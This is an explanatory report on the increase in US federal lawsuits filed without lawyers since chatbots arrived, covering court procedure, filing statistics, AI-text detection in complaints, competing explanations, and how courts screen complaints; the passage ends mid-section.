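# How US federal judges are responding to the rise in AI-assisted lawsuits filed without a lawyer

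## What a federal court must do with a lawsuit filed without a lawyer

Anyone in the United States may bring a civil lawsuit in federal court without a lawyer, which is called suing pro se (Latin for "for oneself"). For about two decades, such cases were a small and steady part of the courts' work, but that changed after chatbots became able to draft legal papers. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, the main study of the change, Shah and Levy (2026) find that, excluding prisoners' cases, there were nearly twice as many pro se cases in fiscal year 2025 (which ended on 30 September 2025) as in an average year before AI. They also find AI-written text in a growing share of complaints. The Decoder, in *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, reports that some judges have imposed fines, and that Patrick Schiltz, chief judge of the federal district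 court in Minnesota, ordered the shredding of any further papers from a man who had sued with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. Schiltz called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

Most pro se cases never require anything so drastic, but they do require a lot of reading, and the law gives judges little freedom to skip it.

### The right to go without a lawyer

The right to represent oneself in federal court dates from section 35 of the Judiciary Act, which became law on 24 September 1789, one day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights. The current statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1654, lets parties conduct their cases "personally or by counsel". Lawyers still debate whether the Constitution protects the same right in civil cases, according to *Pro Se Case Management for Nonprisoner Civil Litigation* (Wood, 2016), a manual for judges from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts'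 research and education agency.

A poor defendant in a criminal case has a right to a lawyer at public expense, but the Supreme Court has refused to extend that right to civil cases. *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts*, a 2018 student comment by Mitchell Levy in the University of Chicago Law Review, traces the decisions. In 1981 the Court found no general right to counsel even for parents who could lose their children. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) all nine justices agreed that a state need not provide a lawyer at a civil contempt hearing that could end in jail, though a majority required other safeguards, such as clear notice of the critical issue and forms that draw out the relevant facts. People with a civil claim who can't afford a lawyer or find a volunteer must therefore represent themselves or drop the claim.

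### From the clerk's counter to a judge

In a hypothetical case, a Minnesota employer fires a warehouse worker a week after she asks for Sundays off to attend church. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has a complaint form for employment discrimination. She fills it in, adds a cover sheet that classifies the case, and gives both to the clerk with the filing fee or an application to sue without prepaying it.

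The U.S. Code, in *District court; filing and miscellaneous fees; rules of court*, sets the base fee at $350. The Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, adds an administrative fee that was long $55. According to Shah and Levy, the $405 total was about double the median fee in state courts. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Oregon lists a new administrative fee of $61, which would bring the total to $411. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana says the new schedule starts on 1 December 2026.

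If she cannot afford the filing fee, a judge reads her statement of income and decides whether to grant a fee waiver, which lawyers call in forma pauperis status. But under 28 U.S.C. § 1915(e)(2), the court must dismiss a fee-waiver case that is frivolous or malicious, or that fails to state a valid claim. The judge can do so before the employer has spent any money on its defense.

The clerk's staff check that the papers are complete, give the case a number and open its docket, the official record of filings and orders. They do not judge the claim's merits, and under the federal rules they cannot refuse a paper just because its form is wrong.

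In many courts, the first person with legal training to read the complaint is a staff attorney, or pro se law clerk. *Pro Se Law Clerks* (U.S. Courts, 2011) traces these posts to a 1975 pilot program for prisoners' petitions; the clerks took on other pro se cases later. One court's job advertisement, *Pro Se Staff Attorney* (federalgovernmentjobs.us), lists duties that include initial screening of non-prisoner cases and drafting orders for the court to sign. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, where self-represented people bring about a quarter of civil filings, has an office of these clerks. They write memoranda and proposed decisions, but a judge decides the case.

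That judge may be a district judge or a magistrate judge. A district judge holds office for life and makes the final decisions in the trial court. A magistrate judge serves a fixed term and handles motions that district judges refer, or the entire case if both parties consent.

Either one must check that the court has jurisdiction, meaning legal power over this type of dispute. Federal courts hear cases that arise under federal law, and disputes between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. Most other disputes belong in state courts, which handle over 90% of civil litigation. The warehouse worker relies on a federal civil rights statute, so she meets this requirement, provided she has first obtained a "right to sue" notice from the federal or state agency that handles job discrimination. Donald Sauve, the plaintiff in the shredding case, first sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and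 a state judge for $275,000 after a divorce. The court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month for lack of jurisdiction.

### Plausible facts, read charitably

The employer's lawyers will probably respond to the complaint with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the worker should lose even if every fact she alleges is true. The judge reads the complaint, the motion and the worker's response.

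For half a century complaints passed this test easily. Under *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), a judge could dismiss only if it was beyond doubt that the plaintiff could prove no set of facts that would entitle her to relief. The Supreme Court dropped that formula in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and required a complaint to state facts that make the claim plausible, not merely possible. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) it applied the new standard to all civil cases. Most state courts require only that the complaint tell the other side what the dispute is about. If the worker writes only that the company "discriminated against me", she has stated a conclusion and will probably lose the motion. She stands a much better chance if she gives the date of her request, the supervisor's reply and the names of colleagues who refused Sunday shifts for other reasons and kept their jobs.

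Judges have an older duty to read complaints by people without lawyers leniently, which softens the plausibility standard. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), the Supreme Court held such complaints to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers", and it repeated the rule two weeks after *Twombly*. Under this rule, called liberal construction, the judge overlooks technical defects and, in the Second Circuit's version, looks for the strongest arguments that the complaint suggests. So the worker need not name the right statute, or any statute. The judge can supply the legal label, but the worker must supply the facts. Wood shows from the decisions of several appeals courts that a self-represented plaintiff still loses if those facts do not make out a plausible claim.

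She may not lose at once, though. Those courts generally expect a judge to allow at least one amended complaint if there is any sign of a valid claim. Some also want the judge to explain what was missing, though a few sentences are enough. When she files the new version, the judge has to review it from the start.

### Evidence, judgment and appeal

If the claim survives, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery, passing documents and answers directly to each other. The court, often through a magistrate judge, sets the timetable and settles disputes over what each side must hand over. Wood recommends an early conference with the parties and quotes Lois Bloom, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, who invites plaintiffs to explain in their own words why they sued. Bloom has found that some people can tell a judge what they could not put in writing.

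The employer may next ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. The judge must then review the evidence, such as sworn statements, emails and personnel files. A plaintiff who objects but offers no evidence will lose, so Wood's suggested practices include a notice explaining what the summary judgment rule requires. If a real dispute remains, the case goes to trial unless the parties settle.

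Without the parties' consent, a magistrate judge cannot issue a final decision on a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment. The magistrate judge instead writes a recommendation. If the worker objects, the district judge must take a fresh look at the parts she disputes, so two judges study the same papers.

The loser can appeal to a regional court of appeals, for a fee of $605 before the December 2026 changes. A panel of judges reviews the trial court's record and the parties' written arguments. Self-represented people are more common in appeals courts than in trial courts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit reports that they account for more than a third of its new appeals and almost a fifth of new civil cases in the district courts below it. How well appeals judges treat them is contentious. Richard Posner, one of the best-known judges in the country, resigned from the Seventh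 Circuit in 2017 partly because he thought his colleagues treated self-represented people unfairly.

### Why the work is heavy and the supply of judges fixed

American procedure relies on opposing lawyers to find the law, sort the facts and expose each other's weak points. When one side has no lawyer, the court does some of that work. Judges and their staff check whether the complaint is frivolous, work out what it means and explain steps that a lawyer would otherwise explain to a client. Before AI, the average pro se case produced about 17 docket entries in its first 180 days, by Shah and Levy's count. An entry may be a motion, a response, an order or a hearing notice, and each takes some of the court's time.

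Judges must also give this help without taking sides, and lawyers disagree about whether they can. Critics cited by Mitchell Levy argue that a judge who guides one party is no longer neutral and puts the other party at a disadvantage, since that party must suffer the consequences of its own lawyer's mistakes. Wood replies that explaining the process is different from arguing the case. The Supreme Court has left some room for both views. It tells judges to read the complaint generously, but it has never interpreted the ordinary rules of civil procedure to excuse mistakes by people without lawyers.

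Reading each complaint more quickly would save time, but good claims might get too little attention or go unnoticed among the many meritless ones, a risk the Supreme Court described in *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989). Bad drafting doesn't reliably show that a claim lacks merit. Bloom says most pro se litigants are frightened, and that a few serial filers give the rest a bad name.

Federal courts also cannot turn cases away wholesale. Shah and Levy compare them with *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that closed to submissions in February 2023 when AI-written stories overwhelmed its editors. A magazine can pause submissions or hire more staff, but only an act of Congress can add life-tenured judges, whose numbers have grown modestly for decades. Even staff jobs may be insecure. U.S. Courts' *Pro Se Law Clerk Job in Pittsburgh, PA* (2026) advertises a year-to-year appointment that depends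 on funding.

### The record before chatbots

From fiscal year 2005 to 2022, self-represented people took part in about 11% of federal civil cases other than prisoners' cases, or some 23,000 cases a year. The 2008 financial crisis had no visible effect on the share. Mitchell Levy, using data from 1998 on, also found a stable share, with plaintiffs lacking lawyers in 9 to 10% of cases and defendants in about 2%. That contradicted a common belief among legal writers that pro se cases were taking up a growing share of the docket. Larger figures usually include prisoners' civil cases, as does the 28% that Tahk (2023) cites for 1999 to 2018.

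*With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, in ABA Journal, reports that plaintiffs without a lawyer lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. The figure comes from Levy's comment, and he counted only non-prisoner cases that ended in a final judgment with a recorded winner. Many civil cases don't end that way. He left out cases that the plaintiff abandoned and cases that settled, so a worker who settled for six months' pay would not be counted. He also left out the 14% of judgments in pro se plaintiffs' cases where the records do not say who won.

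| Type of case | Plaintiff wins, plaintiff has no lawyer | Plaintiff wins, both sides have lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Employment discrimination | 2% | 13% |
| Civil rights | 2% | 18% |
| Contract | 8% | 69% |
| Labor | 10% | 76% |
| All non-prisoner cases | 4% | 51% |

Many lawyers work for a share of the winnings and turn down weak cases, so plaintiffs without lawyers probably have worse claims to begin with. The gap between the columns therefore doesn't measure the value of a lawyer. The table also shows that the odds depend heavily on the kind of case, and our warehouse worker's would be poor even with a lawyer.

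In a 2011 survey, 87 of 90 responding districts had at least one program to help self-represented people, such as handbooks, forms or access to electronic filing. Levy compared districts with and without particular programs and found no clear effect on who won. He also found no clear effect from the special magistrate judge's office for pro se cases that Brooklyn's federal court set up in 2001. The Brooklyn estimate is imprecise, however. Levy reads its margin of error as about half a percentage point either way, but the figures come from a logistic regression, which measures changes in odds. Read that way, they mean the odds of winning could have fallen by a third or risen by two-thirds.

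## How large the increase is and how much of it is due to AI

Non-prisoner pro se filings in the federal courts were steady before AI, averaging 23,210 a year. In fiscal year 2025 the courts received 41,490, or 1.79 times that average. Shah and Levy base these counts on more than 4.5 million civil cases.

The annual totals come from tables published by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Details of individual cases come from a Federal Judicial Center database that records who had a lawyer and what each suit was about. The figures exclude mass litigation, in which thousands of people sue over the same product, because one such episode can dominate the totals. In fiscal year 2020, for example, the federal court for northern Florida recorded 196,000 pro se filings, more than 1,400 times its usual number.

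| Fiscal year | Pro se filings | Share of filings (annual tables) | Share of filings (case database) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 | 23,210 a year | about 11% | about 14% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The case database gives higher shares, probably because it lets Shah and Levy remove more of the mass litigation from the total. Both columns rise by nearly six percentage points.

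Filings rose among people with lawyers as well as those without. Total civil filings in fiscal year 2025 exceeded the pre-AI average by about 31,170, and pro se filings accounted for 18,280 of these, or 59%. People with lawyers filed the other 12,890 or so, an increase of about 7% from a much larger base.

A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), reaches similar results. It examined about 2.8 million non-prisoner filings from fiscal year 2008 to 2025 and counted only cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. The share of such cases rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 16.9% after it. Both studies rely on the Federal Judicial Center's database, so they are not independent checks on each other. But Cohen-Sasson looked more closely at the timing, using interrupted time series analysis. This method fits one trend line to the quarters before an event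 and another to the quarters after it, then tests whether the line jumped at the event or became steeper.

Before ChatGPT's release, the share of lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Afterwards it rose by about three points a year. The immediate jump at the release was about one point, too small to distinguish from chance. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the share was about eight points higher than it would have been under the old trend, and adjusting for the pandemic made almost no difference. This gradual rise is what one would expect if people took up chatbots over several years, whereas a new court rule or a lower filing fee would more likely have caused a sudden jump.

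The full-year counts in both studies end on 30 September 2025, and the increase had not leveled off by then. From July to September, plaintiffs without lawyers brought 22.3% of the cases in Cohen-Sasson's data.

### Who is suing, over what and where

AI should matter more for plaintiffs without lawyers than for defendants without them, because a plaintiff can choose not to sue, while a defendant has to respond with or without a chatbot's help. Shah and Levy find that almost all of the growth is among plaintiffs. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer averaged 19,705 a year in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 and rose to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

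Shah and Levy also expected the growth to be concentrated in certain types of case, and they used a simple economic model to explain why. Someone with a claim can drop it, hire a lawyer or do the work alone. A lawyer is worth hiring if the fee is less than the increase in what the client can expect to win plus the value of the time and trouble saved.

Suppose a lawyer would charge the warehouse worker $6,000, add $5,000 to her expected winnings, and spare her work that she would pay $3,000 to avoid. The lawyer is worth $8,000 to her, so she hires one. If a chatbot helps her write a better complaint in less time, the lawyer's value to her may fall to $5,500, which is less than the fee, and she will sue alone. In the model, AI lowers a lawyer's value by some amount *a*, and everyone whose lawyer used to be worth between the price *p* and *p* + *a* now does without one. A colleague who had given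 up on a similar claim, because writing the complaint was more trouble than the claim was worth, may now sue too. But in a patent dispute, where a good lawyer might add hundreds of thousands of dollars, a $2,500 drop in the lawyer's value would not change the decision to hire one.

To test this, Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people went without lawyers before AI. They labeled the 48 types with the highest shares "simple" and the other 38 "complex". The simple group includes civil rights (51% pro se), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The complex group includes patents (3%), product liability (4%) and insurance (5%). After 2022, the pro se share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. Shah and Levy got similar results when they used other cutoffs.

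The larger increase in the simple group is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because the groups were defined by their share of pro se filings, the same measure being tracked. Anything that raised pro se shares by half, such as a recession, would lift a 30% share to 45% but a 6% share only to 9%, so the simple group would show the larger increase whatever the cause.

Cohen-Sasson avoids this problem by using the courts' own broad case groups.

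| Type of case | Change in the share of plaintiffs without lawyers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Other federal statutes | +8.3 |
| Civil rights | +7.4 |
| Real property | +7.2 |
| Torts (injury and other civil wrongs) | +5.2 |
| Tax | +4.7 |
| Contract | +3.3 |
| Forfeiture and penalties | +1.1 |
| Labor | +0.6 |
| Intellectual property | +0.1 |
| Social Security | −2.3 |
| Immigration | −3.7 |

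The group at the top, a catch-all for suits under federal laws without their own group, started at 11.2%, about the average for all cases, so a high starting point cannot explain its rise. In civil rights cases, the share had been falling by about 0.4 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and then rose by almost five points a year. The share hardly changed in intellectual property cases, where people need a specialist, as Shah and Levy's model predicts.

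Holding the district and type of case constant, Cohen-Sasson also found the odds of a plaintiff lacking a lawyer to be 1.36 times as high after ChatGPT's release as before, whereas the raw shares imply a ratio of about 1.6. Part of the rise is therefore associated with growth in the courts and case types where people often sue without a lawyer, although AI may have caused some of that growth too.

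Shah and Levy compared each state's pro se filings in fiscal year 2025 with its highest year before AI. Filings exceeded the earlier peak in 44 of the 50 states; Arizona, Nevada and Wyoming are among the exceptions. In Minnesota, 2025 filings were 46% above the earlier peak of 289 cases in 2019. Such a widespread increase helps rule out local causes, such as a court that became unusually welcoming to pro se litigants or a legal aid office that closed. But it could also come from a national cause unrelated to AI, such as household debt.

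Most of the new plaintiffs seem to be new to federal court. Preliminary work by Shah and Levy, which could identify plaintiffs only by last name, suggests that repeat filers added little to the increase. Few of the new plaintiffs seem to have replaced a lawyer with AI. In Cohen-Sasson's data, lawyers filed an average of about 1,000 fewer cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, while pro se plaintiffs filed about 2,300 more. Even if AI had replaced a lawyer in all of those 1,000 cases, that would explain less than half of the pro se increase. There is also little evidence of such a switch, since lawyers' civil rights filings rose and their filings under other statutes had begun to fall before ChatGPT's release.

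### AI-written text in the complaints

Filing counts cannot show whether anyone used AI, so both studies also examined the complaints themselves.

Shah and Levy sampled 200 complaints from each calendar year from 2019 to 2026, each time picking a random day and then a random civil case from that day. The complaints came from CourtListener, a public archive of federal court papers that relies on volunteers for uploads. Shah and Levy removed the header that the court's computer adds and ran the full text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram reported any probability above zero that AI had generated the text.

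| Year of complaint | Hits | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% |

Because the samples are small, the 2026 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24%.

The 18% is the share of complaints with AI text in a sample that mixes lawyers' complaints with pro se ones, and Shah and Levy do not give separate rates. *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a Georgetown Law critique of the study, wrongly treats the 18% as the pro se rate and describes all 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented people. The archive has too few pro se cases because the volunteers who upload documents are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true rate for all federal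 complaints is above 18%, and the rate for pro se complaints is higher still.

The Georgetown critique's objections to the detector are stronger. The study that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not test legal writing. Other research has found that detectors wrongly flag writing by people who use English as a second language, and that paraphrasing AI text can hide it almost completely. The complaints from before 2023 partly address the worry about false alarms, because they are real legal documents, nearly all of them certainly written by humans, and Pangram flagged only one in 800. They are less reassuring about immigrants who sue without a lawyer, since the archive holds few pro se complaints. Paraphrasing would make the 18% figure too low.

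*AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, raises a more serious doubt. It reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. Shah and Levy used the same detection rule for every year, so their evidence that AI text is becoming more common is stronger than their evidence of how common it is.

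Cohen-Sasson searched 12,842 pro se complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025 for three traits that researchers have linked to AI writing, rather than using a commercial detector. The complaints all came from civil rights cases or cases under other federal statutes, the two groups where pro se filing grew most.

- Sentences of similar length. Human writers tend to mix long and short sentences more than chatbots do.
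- Many words that chatbots overuse.
- A varied vocabulary, with few repeated words in each stretch of text.

Each complaint gets a rank from 0 to 1 on each trait, with 1 being the most AI-like. A complaint is flagged as AI if its ranks total more than 2.25 out of 3, or an average above the 75th percentile. Some complaints written without AI also score that high, including some from before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share flagged in the earlier years and reports only the increase.

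The net increase was 9.8 percentage points across all complaints, 13.9 points among those that plaintiffs composed freely, and 4.3 points among those on a court's printed form. A form leaves less room for the plaintiff's own prose, so AI text is both less likely and harder to spot. These figures are averages over almost three years, including 2023, when few people were using AI to write complaints, so they do not contradict the higher rate that Shah and Levy found for early 2026.

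Cohen-Sasson ran four checks on the measure. The share of flagged complaints rose along with the number of ChatGPT users and with Google searches for "AI", but this is weak evidence, because any two things that grew steadily from 2023 to 2025 would match. Each trait also moved in the expected direction, by between 1% and 6%. The net figure was 15.4 points with a looser threshold and 10.3 with a stricter one.

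The most convincing evidence of AI use is that the three traits occur together more often since ChatGPT's release. Before it, complaints ranking in the top quarter on all three were 1.3 times as common as would be expected if the traits were unrelated. Afterwards, they were 2.6 times as common. A single tool with a recognizable style would have this effect, but small, unrelated changes in how people write would not.

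Flagged complaints were also more likely to come from people whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample (79%, compared with 70% of the rest). A few serial filers using chatbots therefore can't account for the AI text.

### Whether AI caused the increase

AI probably caused much of the increase, but nobody has measured how much, and neither study claims to have. Chatbots became available to every American with an internet connection at the same time, so researchers have no comparison group of courts or people without AI. Shah and Levy say only that the pattern is hard to explain "without generative AI playing a role".

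In Cohen-Sasson's figures, pro se cases rose from an average of 4,152 per quarter before ChatGPT to 6,423 after it, so about 35% of the recent cases are above the old level. The net share of complaints flagged as containing AI text was about 10%. By a rough estimate, the plaintiffs who filed them would account for little more than a quarter of the increase even if none would have sued without a chatbot, and some surely would have.

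The rest could still be due to AI, because both text tests miss a lot of its use. If the warehouse worker asked a chatbot whether she has a claim, which form to use and what to put in it, and then filled in the form in her own words, neither test would detect the chatbot's help. Shah and Levy's model also includes the possibility that a chatbot tells people about claims they did not know they had. A survey of plaintiffs could measure this kind of help, but neither study included one.

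The Georgetown critique offers two other explanations, money and politics. American households owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more of them were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. People in debt get sued and can't afford lawyers. The critique also points out that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT. By its reading, Shah and Levy's own data show a 42% increase in pro se filings between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis.

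Economic hardship may well lead more people to sue without a lawyer. Shah and Levy see no effect of the economic crisis on the pro se share of cases nationally, but 37 of the 90 districts they list had their busiest pre-AI year for pro se cases between 2010 and 2013. The recent growth is much faster, though, at 52% from fiscal year 2023 to 2025.

The other arguments about money are weaker. People sued over debts are defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. The rise that began in 2021 was mostly a recovery from the pandemic. In the case database, the pro se share fell from 14.1% in fiscal year 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022, and rose above that level only afterward.

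Fee waiver rates are also evidence against poverty as the main cause. Cohen-Sasson reports that 42% of pro se plaintiffs had a fee waiver before ChatGPT and 36% had one afterwards. If those rates hold for all the cases in the study, the number of plaintiffs with a waiver grew by about 30%, and the number who paid the filing fee grew by about 70%. Hardship could still matter for people who can afford the $405 filing fee but not a lawyer.

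The political explanation for the increase is that some people may have sued for themselves because the Trump administration cut back the agencies that used to sue on their behalf. According to the Georgetown Law critique, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions by October 2025, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. A staff attorney at the federal court in Minnesota saw non-prisoner filings rise by half from about March 2025, two months after the administration took office.

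But more than half of the rise in the pro se share came in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the 2024 election. The share rose by 3.1 percentage points that year and by 2.3 in fiscal year 2025. The number of cases fits the political explanation better, since it grew by about 4,100 in 2024 and 10,000 in 2025. The cutbacks may therefore have added to an increase already under way.

Immigration could also have contributed. Shah and Levy list it among the areas with the largest pro se increases, but in Cohen-Sasson's data the pro se share of immigration cases fell. These findings can both be true if immigration cases filed with lawyers grew even faster than those filed without them. The best-documented surge, in Vermont suits over delays in processing immigration applications, never added more than half a percentage point to the national pro se share.

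Shah and Levy's "simple" group also includes petitions by immigrants who challenge their detention. These petitions will increase if the government detains more people, whether or not anyone uses AI. Immigrants filed 9,591 of them from fiscal year 2015 to 2022, a little over half without a lawyer, or about 650 pro se petitions a year. Those pro se petitions would have had to grow almost thirtyfold to account for the whole increase of 18,280 cases. They could account for some of it, but Shah and Levy give no separate count for later years.

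AI fits more of the evidence than any other single cause. None of these rival explanations accounts for the AI text in the complaints. They also don't explain why pro se filing grew so much in some areas of law and hardly at all in intellectual property, although the Georgetown critique suggests that patent owners are rich enough to hire lawyers in any economy.

### State courts

Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts. They argue that if people can use AI to sue in federal court, it should be even more useful in state court, where suing is cheaper, the rules are simpler and many more people already went without lawyers.

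The first systematic evidence came in November 2026, when Stanford researchers published *Detection Objection*, a study of complaints in four state courts. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers found legal documents they could be sure involved AI in a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who collects cases in which judges have caught parties citing fictitious decisions. They used these filings and a set of comparison documents to build a test for AI detectors. They then estimated what share of each year's complaints looked more like the filings with invented citations than like complaints from before ChatGPT.

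In Santa Clara County, California, the share of complaints with signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco. Both figures exclude debt collection cases. The increase was steepest among people without lawyers. Signs of AI appeared in 19% of their Santa Clara complaints in 2024 and 72% in 2026, compared with about a third of lawyers' complaints in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

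These rates are well above the 18% that Shah and Levy found in federal complaints, but the comparison is unreliable. The two teams calibrated their detectors differently, and the range of 10% to 98% came from these Santa Clara complaints. Santa Clara County is also in Silicon Valley, where people probably started using chatbots earlier than in most of the country.

More importantly, the Stanford figures measure AI use in complaints, not the number of complaints filed. If every plaintiff in a county used a chatbot but all of them would have sued anyway, the county's rate would be 100% and its judges would have no extra work. Testing the prediction would require counting pro se filings in state courts over many years, as Shah and Levy did for the federal courts. They have begun to do this with the available state data.

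The Santa Clara figures also show that lawyers use AI to draft complaints. The share of complaints with signs of AI appears to be only slightly higher among all complaints there than among those filed by lawyers, so lawyers probably filed most of the complaints with signs of AI.

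## Screening new complaints

Before a lawsuit can proceed, the court must decide whether it belongs there. How closely the court must examine the case at this stage depends partly on whether the plaintiff paid the filing fee, and most of the additional plaintiffs since 2022 have paid it.

### The checks in order

The judge starts with jurisdiction, because a court without legal power over a dispute can only dismiss it. Rule 12(h)(3) of the federal civil rules requires dismissal whenever the judge finds that the court lacks this power, even if nobody has objected. The dismissal does not decide who was right, so the plaintiff can usually still sue in state court if the deadline has not passed.

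The next question is venue, meaning which of the 94 federal districts should hear the case. This is normally the district where the defendant is based or where the main events took place. If the warehouse worker had moved to Chicago after losing her job, she would normally still have to sue in Minnesota. A judge can transfer a case filed in the wrong district instead of dismissing it. But venue rules mainly protect defendants, and a defendant who doesn't object to venue in its first response loses the right to do so.

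The judge rules on any request for a fee waiver, which many courts do first, and then decides whether the complaint is frivolous. In *Neitzke v. Williams*, the Supreme Court defined a frivolous complaint as one with no arguable basis in law or in fact. In *Denton v. Hernandez* (1992), it allowed judges to reject allegations that are fanciful or delusional, but not those that are merely unlikely. A judge could therefore dismiss as frivolous a worker's claim that her employer read her thoughts through a dental filling, but could not dismiss her claim that twelve colleagues plotted to get her fired just because it is improbable.

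A complaint can be rational and still fail to state a claim, for example if its only allegation is that the company "discriminated against me". The judge will normally dismiss such a complaint with leave to amend, which gives the plaintiff a few weeks to file a better version. Judges refuse leave when no added fact could help. For instance, judicial immunity bars a suit for damages against a state judge over a divorce ruling, no matter how the plaintiff rewrites the complaint.

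### Who gets an automatic review

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1915(e)(2), a court must dismiss a defective fee-waiver case whenever it finds the defect. This duty also covers claims for money from an immune defendant. The law's rationale is that people who sue for free don't have a fee to make them think twice. Congress added failure to state a claim as a ground for dismissal in 1996. Before then, under *Neitzke*, a judge could not use the fee-waiver law to dismiss a complaint that failed to state a claim but was not frivolous.

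No statute requires the same review of a non-prisoner's complaint once the filing fee is paid. Judges can still dismiss such a complaint on their own initiative, but appeals courts differ on when they may do so. The Second Circuit held in *Fitzgerald v. First East Seventh Street Tenants* (2000) that a judge may dismiss a frivolous complaint even if the plaintiff has paid the fee. Under *Apple v. Glenn* (1999), a judge in the Sixth Circuit must normally give the plaintiff a chance to amend first, unless the allegations are so insubstantial that the court has no jurisdiction.

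| Defect in the complaint | Plaintiff has a fee waiver | Plaintiff paid the fee |
|---|---|---|
| No jurisdiction | Court must dismiss | Court must dismiss |
| Frivolous | Court must dismiss | Court may dismiss, in some circuits only after a warning |
| Immune defendant | Court must dismiss | Court usually waits for the defendant's motion |
| No plausible claim | Court must dismiss, usually with leave to amend | Court usually waits for the defendant's motion, or warns the plaintiff first |

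The last row matters most in practice. If the warehouse worker has a fee waiver and files her one-sentence accusation, the court should catch the problem before her employer has to respond. If she pays the filing fee, it will probably go to the employer, who will then pay lawyers to explain what is wrong with it.

Cohen-Sasson found that the fee-waiver rate fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the share of pro se cases outside the automatic review rose from about 58% to 64%. The number of pro se cases also grew. If these rates hold for all the pro se cases in the study, plaintiffs paid the fee in roughly three in four of the additional cases.

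The gap looks even wider for complaints with AI text. Among recent free-form complaints in civil rights cases and cases under other federal statutes, 27% of those flagged for AI text had a fee waiver, compared with 24% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Both figures are well below the overall rate, so the long, free-form complaints in which chatbots do most of the writing usually don't get the automatic review.

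### What the reader finds

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim (2026, *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*) that she is seeing "better-drafted pleadings" and gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those people write themselves. Some filings used to be handwritten and took a long time to decipher. Now she can generally follow the argument, so she can do more to help. She also said she has to be careful, because some filings contain errors and invented cases. Braswell uses AI herself to vet court documents, so she may be more comfortable with AI-written text than most judges, but Kim reports that many others also find these cases easier to rule on.

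Steven Donohue, a staff attorney who screens pro se cases for a federal court, has noticed disputes that belong in state court being rewritten as federal claims.

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $2,000 deposit. If the tenant writes by hand that he wants his deposit back, the reader can see at once that this is a state-law dispute far below the $75,000 minimum, and the court will dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction. If he asks a chatbot for help with a federal lawsuit, it may instead describe a "deprivation of property without due process" under 42 U.S.C. § 1983, a federal statute for suing people who abuse government power. The claim will fail because a private landlord does not act for the government. But under *Bell v. Hood* (1946), a court generally has jurisdiction to consider even a weak federal claim, unless it is wholly insubstantial or a mere pretext. The tenant's complaint may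 therefore have moved from the first row of the table to the last. If he paid the filing fee, the landlord may have to hire a lawyer to get it dismissed.

Donohue's and Braswell's observations are compatible, because good prose helps a judge understand what the plaintiff is arguing but can also make it harder to tell what happened.

AI-flagged complaints also cite more law when plaintiffs don't use a court form. Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words in such complaints, compared with 4.4 in other recent free-form complaints and 4.0 in those from before ChatGPT. On court forms, the flagged complaints had fewer citations.

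At this stage, a complaint needs dates, names and events, which a chatbot has only if the plaintiff supplies them. It hardly needs citations. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are better at writing formal, citation-heavy prose than at giving a specific account of what happened to one person, which may partly explain why courts dismiss AI-flagged complaints more often.

### Whether polished text deserves a charitable reading

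Courts developed liberal construction, the practice of reading filings by people without lawyers leniently, when those filings rarely read like a lawyer's work. An employer defending a lawsuit might now fairly ask why a judge should overlook defects in a complaint that reads as if a law firm had drafted it.

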